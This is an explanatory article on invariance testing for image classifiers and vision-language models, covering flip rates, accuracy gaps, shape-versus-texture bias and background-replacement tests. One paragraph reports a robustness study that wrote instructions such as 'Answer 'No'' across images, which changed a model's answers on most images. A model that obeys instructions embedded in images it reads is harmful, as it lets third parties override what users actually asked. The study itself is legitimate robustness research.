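# Invariance tests for image classifiers: how background and lighting come to count as irrelevant

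## What an invariance test is

An invariance test changes something in a picture that should not matter and checks whether a program that labels pictures still gives the same answer. For example, a tester might cut a cow out of a photograph of a meadow at noon, put it on a beach, and darken the whole picture until it could pass for evening. Most people would agree that the label "cow" should stay the same. "Meadow" should change, and "noon" probably should too. The pixels alone can't determine which labels should stay the same, because that depends on what the program is for, and someone has to decide its purpose before the test begins.

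An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "sheep" or "camel". Developers collect correctly labelled images, often thousands or millions of them, rather than writing rules for recognising cows. They randomly set some aside as test data and use the rest as training data. A learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels for the training images mostly match the correct ones. Because the split is random, the test data are distributed like the training data, and a high test score is good evidence that the classifier will do well on more images of the same kind.

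It is much weaker evidence about anything else. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, nearly every cow in the test data does too, and a classifier that relies on the grass will score well on both. Relying on the grass would be a shortcut, a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. The cow on the beach is a very small test of this kind. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, describe a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics there had taken them in poor light.

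### Choosing the set of changes

Write f for the classifier, x for an image and f(x) for the label that comes out. Write T for a change to the image, so that T(x) is the changed image, and S for a set of such changes. The classifier is invariant under S if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every change T in S.

Liao's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (2024), uses a slightly different condition, which requires any two changed versions of an image to get the same label. The two conditions are equivalent if the set of changes includes leaving the image as it is. There are far too many possible images to verify either condition in full, so testers use a sample of images and usually a sample of changes.

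Adding changes to S can only make the condition harder to meet. A classifier that outputs "cow" for every image meets it for any S, so invariance alone does not show that a classifier is good.

The tester has to choose S, because neither the formula nor the test results determine it. The results can show which changes alter the label, but not which changes should. If the move to the beach alters the output, that is a fault when the question is "what animal is this?" but correct when the question is "where was this taken?", since a classifier that still returned "meadow" would then be wrong. (Strictly, an edited photograph was taken wherever the camera stood, but testers normally choose to go by what the picture shows.) For "what time of day is it?", the beach should make no difference, but the classifier should use the darkening as evidence. Whether each edit belongs in S therefore depends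 on the question. A requirement of this kind, which rests on a stated purpose and not on the data alone, could be called interest-relative invariance, though that is a description and not an established technical term.

Sometimes the answer should change when the image does. If a model has to locate a cow and someone shifts the image to the left, the model's answer should shift left too. Liao treats this separately, as equivariance.

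An ordinary classifier's list of labels fixes the question it answers. A vision-language model takes a picture together with a question in words, so the question can change each time, and the right S changes with it. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) encountered this problem in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* when they rotated images by 30 degrees. Rotation should not affect whether there is an elephant in the room, but it may well affect whether a squirrel is climbing up, and one of their question collections contains many questions of the second kind.

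Their results also show how much a single member of S can affect the outcome of a test. They applied 27 changes to each image: small sideways shifts, padding, cropping, rescaling, rotation, and red text near the centre with a phrase such as "Answer 'No'". On 560 images, a May 2024 version of the model GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 93% of them. The red text alone affected 92%, and no other type of change affected more than 19%. An instruction written across a picture may not be an irrelevant change, and Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves call it the least benign of their perturbations. Without it, the test would have produced a much lower overall figure for the same model.

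In Liao's thesis, the attributes a model should be invariant to depend on the application. A surveillance system should detect people at any size, but a model that grades vegetables by size must not be invariant to size. Liao assumes that developers will choose these attributes for each application, and leaves the study of such requirements to future work. Liao expects that much of this work could eventually be automated, once a testing framework has gathered enough knowledge about many applications.

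Statisticians who study causation have made a similar point. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, note that a model may be invariant to some changes and not to others, so invariance is always relative to a certain set of changes. They are discussing relations between variables, such as brain activity and reaction time, that hold across people or experiments, but the same logic applies to the label a classifier gives an edited picture. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, also distinguishes the environments covered by the data from the larger class of interest, such as ten countries from all the countries in the world. His statistical test can check invariance only across those ten. Similarly, someone who tries twenty beaches and then claims invariance to beaches is assuming that the untested beaches would give the same result.

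### Target, modifier, domain, tolerance

The claim "This classifier is robust" is therefore incomplete. Freiesleben and Grote say it must specify four things: the target (what should stay stable), the modifier (what someone changes), the domain (the range of changes considered), and the tolerance (how much instability one will accept). On their definition, a target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance.

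They also give this as a formula. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with T above, it reads

d(t, t after setting the modifier to m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where t is the target, D the domain, α the tolerance, and d some measure of distance between two states of the target. The strict condition f(T(x)) = f(x) is the special case in which t is the label of one image, d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, and α is 0.

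For the cow, the target could be the animal labels that a classifier gives to 100 photographs of cows. The two modifiers are background and brightness. The domain for brightness is easy to specify because brightness can be measured on a scale. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, darkens images by multiplying brightness by 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, and a tester might allow any multiplier from 1 down to 0.3. Backgrounds have no such scale. Liao points out that people define variation in background by meaning, often subjectively, so the tester has to describe or list the allowed backgrounds, such as sandy beaches in daylight with no other animals in view. The tolerance might be two changed labels in 100. The tester chooses all of these values, and another tester with a different use in mind could defend different ones.

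Freiesleben and Grote tie the tolerance to the stakes, so it should be much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that picks out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Their definition is also causal, because it concerns what would happen to the target if someone intervened on the modifier, whether or not anyone does. Counterfactual invariance applies the same idea to a single prediction. It requires that the prediction would have been the same if the irrelevant factor had taken another value, all else equal.

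Testers usually produce the change in one of three ways. They can edit an existing image, as with the cow pasted onto the beach. They can simulate the scene by rendering computer models of the cow and the beach under any chosen lighting. Or they can take new photographs, for example of a real cow on a beach at dusk.

### Flip rate and accuracy gap

Testers commonly report either the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the changed ones, or the flip rate, which is the share of images whose prediction differs after the change. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the model's performance for the accuracy gap and its predictions for the flip rate, and the two measures can differ widely.

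Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly before the change and 85 after it. The accuracy gap is 5 points. To find the number of changed predictions, let a be the number of images that go from right to wrong, b the number that go from wrong to right, and c the number that go from one wrong label to another. Then 90 − a + b = 85, so a = b + 5, and the number of changed predictions is

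a + b + c = 5 + 2b + c.

Only ten images were wrong to begin with, so b + c cannot exceed 10. The total is smallest when b and c are both 0, and largest when b is 10 and c is 0.

| | Right to wrong (a) | Wrong to right (b) | Wrong to another wrong (c) | Changed predictions | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 points |
| One case in between | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 points |
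| Most | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 5 points |

A gap of 5 points is thus compatible with a flip rate anywhere from 5% to 25%.

This happens with real models. Saxena and colleagues split each loss of accuracy into harmful flips, from right to wrong, and helpful flips, from wrong to right. One of their changes, histogram equalisation, spreads the brightness values of an image more evenly over the available range. On MMMU-Pro, a collection of hard exam-style questions with ten options each, it produced 2.7% harmful and 2.6% helpful flips, averaged over nine models. The accuracy gap was 0.1 points, although at least 5.3% of the answers had changed. The true share is probably higher, because the count omits moves from one wrong option to another, and these models got between 58% and 69% of the unaltered questions wrong. (When Saxena and colleagues write "flip rate" without further comment, they mean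 the harmful flips only, so their figures under that name are not comparable with a count of all changed answers.)

When a test makes many changes to each image, it can count the changes that alter the answer or the images with at least one altered answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, depending on the model, between 4% and 9% of individual changes altered the answer on their main question collection. For most of the models, about a third of the images had at least one altered answer among the 27 changes. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small recent model, whose answer changed at least once for 37.6% of images under changes meant to preserve meaning. The share of images affected can rise as more changes are tried, so it is hard to interpret without the list of changes.

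A large practical advantage of a flip rate is that nobody needs to know the correct answer to measure it. Software testers value the same property in metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs must relate when inputs change. But a model can be consistently wrong and still pass. A classifier that labels the cow "horse" in the meadow, on the beach and in the dark has a flip rate of zero. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) proposes a method for undoing flips caused by blur, compression or a shift in exposure, and it defines a flip as a change from the model's own first answer. If that first answer was wrong and the blur corrected it, restoring the error counts as a success.

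The accuracy gap does not reveal the problem with the "horse" classifier either, because an image misclassified both before and after the change adds nothing to the gap. Only plain accuracy does. Saxena and colleagues report a similar case, in which Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly and removing the images entirely lowered its accuracy by only 7.1 points. Across all the changes they tried, its helpful flips outnumbered its harmful ones. They read this as strong evidence that the model barely relies on the images for such questions. Such a model will look very robust to changes in the images. This case does not show how often stability misleads, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that stable answers were far more likely to be correct than unstable ones.

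### Behaviour across a range

Both measures also reduce a range of changes to one number. Liao's simplest example is a model that does well on images rotated by up to 10 degrees and badly on images rotated further. Its average over all angles will be poor, but it may be usable for a camera fixed level to a wall, and someone who has only the average cannot know that.

Liao instead compares every setting with every other. For rotation, one turns each test image by every whole degree from −15 to +15, which makes 31 versions. One then reads off a number for each version at some point in the network, such as the classifier's highest confidence in any label. For every pair of angles, one takes the difference between the two numbers for each image, squares it, averages over the test images and takes the square root. This gives a 31-by-31 grid, which Liao calls a variance matrix. Values on the diagonal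 are zero because each angle is compared with itself, and one would expect values to rise smoothly towards the corners where the angles are furthest apart. A sudden jump at one angle, or a difference between left and right turns, is a reason to look closer.

To show what this adds, Liao picked twelve networks trained on the same collection of small photographs. Their robust accuracy, which credits an image only if the network is right at every angle, was between 64.3% and 68.0%, but their grids looked quite different. Three hired specialists judged by majority vote that five of the networks were invariant to rotation and seven were not. One network they rejected had a higher robust accuracy (67.7%) than one they accepted (65.5%).

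The specialists' verdicts partly reflect how the networks were trained, not only how they behaved. The specialists had information about each network's training, and the labelling guideline required training on rotations that covered the whole tested range. The rejected network had trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the accepted one on rotations of up to 90. Liao acknowledges that there is no clean ground truth to check the verdicts against. The finding that similar scores can come from different grids does not depend on the verdicts.

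Testing only the two ends of a range is also unsafe, because accuracy in the middle may not lie between the results at the ends. Saxena and colleagues applied 42 types of change at three strengths each. The loss of accuracy did not grow steadily with strength in 30% of cases on MMBench, a collection of more visual questions, and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. Some of this must be noise, especially on MMMU-Pro, where they used 532 questions and a single answer changes accuracy by almost 0.2 points.

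## Shape against texture: human vision as the standard

A tester deciding what a classifier should ignore can start from what people ignore. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and label, because it had been using the object's position instead of its shape.

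The moons were also smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have worked too. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training data showed which of the three rules they wanted. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

### Four nested sets of rules

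They sort decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. An example is to answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of these work only there, because they depend on accidents of the particular training pictures.
3. Rules that also work on test data distributed like the training data. Position, pixel count and shape all belong here.
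4. The intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution tests.

Shortcuts are the rules in the third set that are not in the fourth.

Labelled data are enough to narrow the first set to the second and the second to the third. The last step depends on what the classifier is for, as with the cow on the beach. If the classifier were meant to check whether a machine had printed symbols in the right corners, the label should depend on the corner, and shape would be the shortcut.

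Geirhos and colleagues accept this. They write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations and would typically sort the toy pictures by shape. They also note a limit to using human vision as the standard (one of four justifications compared in the section on chest X-rays), since the aim in medical or safety-critical uses may be to improve on human performance rather than copy it.

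### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test of whether classifiers see as people do came two years earlier. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) asked whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape or by surface texture. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

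The researchers first removed texture from the images. People recognized black silhouettes and edge drawings well, but the networks did much worse. Silhouettes and drawings look very unlike the photographs the networks had trained on, so unfamiliarity alone could explain the failures. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

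They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and elephant, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The elephant textures showed skin, and the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of the networks they were testing classified correctly, so that a bad source picture could not explain a later error.

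A technique called style transfer then combined the pictures. It adjusts an image's pixels step by step to meet two goals, measured with a neural network. The network's features should respond in the same places as they do for the photograph of the cat, which preserves the outlines. They should also occur together as often as they do in the photograph of elephant skin, regardless of where they are in the image. The resulting image has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin.

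The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. The researchers used 1,280, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted. Ten observers, aged 20 to 29, saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise intended to limit further processing in the brain. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers translated their answers from ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16.

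The measure is called shape bias:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

where N(shape) is the number of images labelled according to the shape and N(texture) the number labelled according to the texture. Images that got any other label are left out.

The observers had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's most confident answer was "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

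Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Since the architecture was the same, they concluded that the preference for texture came from ImageNet, not the network's design. Another of their results makes this plausible. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects, still had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10% on the repainted version. Texture was therefore a rule of the third kind. It worked well enough on ImageNet, but in repainting the photographs the researchers decided that this should not be sufficient.

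The network trained only on repainted images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections and then again on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. According to the paper's subtitle, shape bias also improves robustness, and the network trained on repainted images withstood most of the distortions in the main experiments better than the standard one. But on ImageNet-C, a separate set of 15 corruptions, its error score was slightly worse (77.3 against 76.7, where lower is better). A network trained on both kinds of image scored 69.3, so the variety of the training images may have mattered more there than shape bias.

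Researchers still treat shape bias as a goal. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies the same formula to networks whose training is modelled on human visual development. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding a network's training with language shifts its choices from texture towards shape, which it describes as a move towards human-like perception. Both papers use human vision as the standard, as the original experiment did.

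### Tests chosen because models fail them

The 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues sets three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The test data must differ clearly from the training data, the test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out white noise, and most current models must perform poorly on it. The paper's encouraging examples include cue-conflict images, ImageNet-C, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that a later section describes.

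The third condition has a practical purpose. Many conceivable tests are uninteresting, and people with limited time and resources may want to concentrate on difficult ones. This makes sense for finding out whether a model relies on an unintended rule, since one kind of failure can be enough to show it. It is a poor way to find out how often a model fails in use. If one sorts the inputs a model receives into separate conditions, that figure is

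failure rate in use = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of inputs in the condition) × (failure rate in the condition).

A test built around one difficult condition estimates how often a classifier fails under that condition, but not how often the condition occurs in use. Suppose a classifier mislabels 80% of cows on beaches. Beach pictures add 0.4 percentage points to its failure rate on cows if they make up one in 200 of the cow pictures it receives, and 40 points if they make up half. Photographs of cats with elephant skin almost never occur, so failures on cue-conflict images add almost nothing directly to the failure rate in use, though they can help explain the failures that do occur.

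The condition also hides the tests that models pass. If a researcher tries 20 kinds of change, finds that models cope with 19 and publishes only the other one, readers don't learn about the 19 successes. ImageNet-A, also on the paper's list, is a more extreme case. It consists of natural photographs that several leading models consistently classified wrongly, so those models were bound to do badly on it. A test also stops meeting the third condition, and so stops counting as good, if next year's models pass it, even though its pictures and their correct labels haven't changed.

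### Is "cat" the correct answer?

Cue-conflict images meet the second condition less well. The observers' instructions in 2018 included the sentence "There is no right or wrong answer". In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, which Geirhos co-wrote, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that either label or both would be correct from the image alone. They prefer the shape label because people do. The figure of 95.9% therefore measures what ten people tended to choose, not accuracy.

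Those choices also depended on the instructions. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, and their shape bias was still about 70%. The researchers take this as evidence that people find shape extremely hard to ignore, which seems right. But under those instructions "elephant" is the correct answer, and by that standard these observers did badly.

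The response screen may have encouraged shape answers as well. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that the screen's icons were silhouettes, which an unsure observer could match to the outline in the image. They used written category names in their own experiment.

People also often cannot recognise what is in the images. Geirhos and colleagues had said in a footnote that a substantial fraction seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured this with 88 participants, who identified the shape in some images and the texture in others. For cue-conflict images, agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In one of their examples, a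 keyboard with elephant skin, the keyboard is unrecognisable, so human vision cannot serve as the standard for the correct label. The choice between shape and texture also varies strongly with the object, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), so an overall percentage depends on which categories the test includes.

### Problems with the score

The formula for shape bias leaves out images that a model labels by neither shape nor texture. Kim and colleagues compare a model that labels 8% of the images by shape and 2% by texture with one that labels 80% by shape and 20% by texture. Both have a shape bias of 80%. If the experiment is treated as an invariance test in which models should ignore texture, and both models labelled the original photographs correctly, the first has a flip rate of 92% and the second 20%. Shape bias can also rise because a model has become worse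 at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

The measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" but the test has no rabbit category, a scorer using only the permitted categories will count the network's highest-ranked answer among them, perhaps "cat". Kim and colleagues averaged results over a group of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With all labels allowed, 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels allowed and 40% with the restricted list.

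Another objection is that style transfer covers the whole image, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture, since convolutional networks add up local evidence from everywhere in the image. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a direct test that removed the texture from the background and kept it on the object. This should make little difference if the score measures how well a network represents shape, but the scores of ordinary networks rose by about as much as training on stylised images raises them on the standard test.

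In a control experiment in the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the rest of the image white. People still favoured shape, and the networks' preference for texture became weaker. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret than the style-transfer ones because shape and texture were less distinct in them. They took the result as broad support for their main finding. It does support a difference between people and networks, but it also fits the objection that background texture had made that difference look larger.

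### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid the conflict by weakening one feature of an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and 20 human participants, each of whom saw only one version of any photograph.

To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, they used a 6-by-6 grid. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

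| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept almost 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed and only 28% when the local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Better training greatly reduces this reliance, and CLIP comes closest to people.

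The columns are not fully comparable because the changes are not equally strong. In a separate check with nearly the same settings, the researchers found that, by their measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would probably lose more from the shuffle. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds block-like artefacts.

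Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, since people and networks saw the same images. The basic ResNet-50 still looks unusually dependent on texture in these comparisons. With smoothing, it lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost 2.1%, about a tenth as much. With the finer shuffle, it lost 72.4% and people lost 23.7%, about a third as much. The human losses from smoothing are too small for the first ratio to be precise, but these results give little reason to think that this network uses texture as people do.

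The dispute is partly about definitions. In the 2018 paper, texture includes any region with uniform statistics, even if it contains small shapes, such as the bottles in a picture full of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those bottles as local shape. A network that recognises objects from small local details could therefore be "texture-biased" under the first definition and "reliant on local shape" under the second.

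The cue-conflict test measures which of two conflicting cues determines the answer, while the suppression test measures how much accuracy depends on one cue when the others remain available. People prefer shape but can often recognize objects without much of it. They chose shape 96% of the time in the first test, and lost only 3.5% of their accuracy in the second when the global shape was broken up.

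Kim and colleagues criticise both approaches and offer a third. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry. They used 6,000 photographs to produce images that each show only one cue. Each image scores 1 divided by the correct label's position in the model's full ranking, so second place scores 1/2. The average score for each cue is the model's sensitivity to it. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, nearly an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

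These images are much clearer to people, with agreement of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. But the near-even balance is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose half the categories for their shapes and half for their textures. They also validated the test by checking that methods expected to increase shape preference did so. The results match what they already believed about those methods, which is useful but not independent evidence. They still define both cues by human perception, so human vision remains the standard.

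### When texture is the right thing to use

Whether texture should count as irrelevant depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Disrupting shape hurt performance most on everyday photographs. Medical models depended more on colour, except on a set of greyscale chest X-rays. Models for satellite and aerial images depended most on texture, perhaps because categories such as fields and residential areas have repeating patterns and no characteristic outline.

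These results show what the models relied on, which may not be what they should rely on. Still, someone mapping farmland has no obvious reason to want a classifier that ignores crop texture. Burgert and colleagues also cite a warning from work on skin lesions that pushing medical models towards shape may do harm. The 2020 caveat about medical and safety-critical uses allows for such cases, in which a low shape bias would not be a fault.

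### Vision-language models

A tester can tell a vision-language model in words which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans. Most of the models also had a higher shape bias than a version of CLIP that many of them use to process images, which scored roughly 60%.

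They then changed the question to ask for the shape or for the texture. Asking for texture usually had the larger effect. Prompts found by an automated search moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% without much change in the share of images that got one of the two labels. Even with the best texture prompt, about half of the model's shape-or-texture answers named the shape. Naming the shape is an error under that prompt, but people made this error even more often. The models in this study, which include GPT-4V and the first version of Gemini Pro Vision, are now several generations old.

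Later studies disagree. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models, unlike people, rely on texture more than shape. *ChromouVQA* (2025) found that such models do well on clean silhouettes, which have no texture, but fail when the shape is hidden in a field of coloured patterns. People did much better than the models. The paper attributes the failure to difficulty separating a figure from its background, which is a different weakness from preferring texture.

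Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, report nearly the opposite for silhouettes. They tested 26 models on ordinary colour pictures and on white silhouettes against black, and describe a severe collapse on the silhouettes that they call universal. In their main collection of 1,160 Pokémon, cartoon creatures from a video game, GPT-4.1 named 79.0% correctly in colour and 49.5% from silhouettes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.2% to 23.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.1% to 53.1%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed (27.6% to 27.4%), and 16 open models lost less than one point on average on a collection of thin objects, so the collapse was not universal.

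Besides texture, a silhouette removes colour, background and all the lines inside the outline, so the drop does not isolate the contribution of texture. The researchers also shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels across, and they acknowledge that low resolution may have caused some of the errors. It is also unclear whether the change always preserves the label. On a collection of 200 bird species, no model identified a single silhouette for 137 of them. If two species differ only in plumage, their silhouettes may not be enough to tell them apart.

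Baranwal and colleagues say that dedicated fans name about 70% of first-generation Pokémon from silhouettes and almost none of the later ones. The first generation makes up 19.6% of the collection, so a fan who named 70% of it and none of the rest would score about 14% overall. Most of the open models scored a few per cent or less, well below the fans, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two strongest models on silhouettes, scored about 50%. If human performance is the standard, these two models exceed it several times over.

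## Replacing the background behind an object: ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) replaced the background and left the object unchanged. This let them measure how much a classifier relied on the background, which a silhouette cannot show because it removes too much else. They treated the background as irrelevant because ImageNet's labels name objects, but did not claim that it always is. They write that relying on backgrounds may be undesirable in some applications, and that people use backgrounds too, for instance when the object is blurry.

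### Nine classes, eight versions

Most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories had too few photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is. The researchers therefore merged 370 categories into nine broad classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, so random guessing is right 11.1% of the time.

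The researchers cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates an object's outline from a rough box around it. They checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs, such as those that still included a lot of background. They then made seven edited versions of their image collection, ImageNet-9.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle in its place | Kept |
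| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of a strip of the background | Kept |
| No-FG | Black shape with the object's outline | Kept |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

The backgrounds for the last three versions come from Only-BG-T. Xiao and colleagues chose the crude method of copying a strip because a neural network that fills gaps is also trained on photographs. It may fill a hole cut in a flower with an insect.

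### Comparing pasted images with other pasted images

The obvious measure would be accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on images with random backgrounds. But a pasted object can have rough edges and a thin rim of its old surroundings, and a classifier may fail because of these marks. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand. Both contain pasted objects, so most of the effect of the editing should cancel out, and what remains is the effect of the background's class:

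background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The choice of measure matters a lot for two versions of ResNet-50, the convolutional network from the shape and texture experiments. One was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other only on a larger set of images from the nine classes.

| | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
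| Trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 19.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 20.7 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks look about equally dependent on backgrounds when judged by their total loss of accuracy from the original images to Mixed-Rand, where the background comes from a random class. But the background gap, which is the drop from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points for the ImageNet network and 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 for the other. The ImageNet network lost 19.9 points in total, 13.9 of them already on Mixed-Same, where the background still came from the right class.

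Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on ImageNet makes the gap smaller. Training on finer categories reduced it by at most 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

The gap probably understates how much backgrounds matter. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet categories, so a seabird placed in a forest could still count as having a same-class background. And if the random class can be the object's own, as the description suggests, about one in nine Mixed-Rand images has a matching background. In Mixed-Next the background never matches, and the network trained on the nine classes scored 71.2% there, 18.7 points below its score on Mixed-Same.

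Another well-known figure from the paper lacks this control. Xiao and colleagues say that standard models *require* the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. They counted the images that a network classified correctly in the original version but wrongly in Mixed-Rand. That network scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so it lost 12 points even when the new background came from the right class. Some of the 35% must therefore be due to the pasting or to differences within a class.

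### What the background alone gives away

Networks trained only on images with the objects removed still labelled between 42% and 49% of the original photographs correctly, about four times the rate of guessing. This shows that the backgrounds contain useful information about the label, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. The two versions of ResNet-50 also differed on Only-BG-T, where the one trained on ImageNet scored 17.8% and the one trained on the nine classes scored 43.6%.

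It's hard to remove an object without leaving a trace. No-FG leaves a black silhouette of the object, and a network trained on such images scored 70.9% on test images of the same kind, presumably in part by recognising the silhouettes. A black rectangle still reveals the object's size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues estimated this effect using a network trained only on objects against black, with no backgrounds in its training images. It scored about 23% on the two versions that hide the whole bounding box, roughly twice the rate of guessing. So a few points of a network's score on "backgrounds" may come from the size of the missing object.

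### The worst background for each object

Mixed-Rand measures the average effect of changing the background, but Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst case. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. For example, the classifier labeled 66.55% of non-insect objects "insect" on at least one insect background, and the most effective single background caused this error for 52% of non-insect objects.

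The search counts an object as vulnerable if any one of many backgrounds succeeds, so the 87.5% figure can only rise as one tries more backgrounds. The same applies to the 27 edits that Rosenfeld and colleagues tried on each image. The figure is therefore not the error rate to expect in use. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes mislabelled 24.4% of the images.

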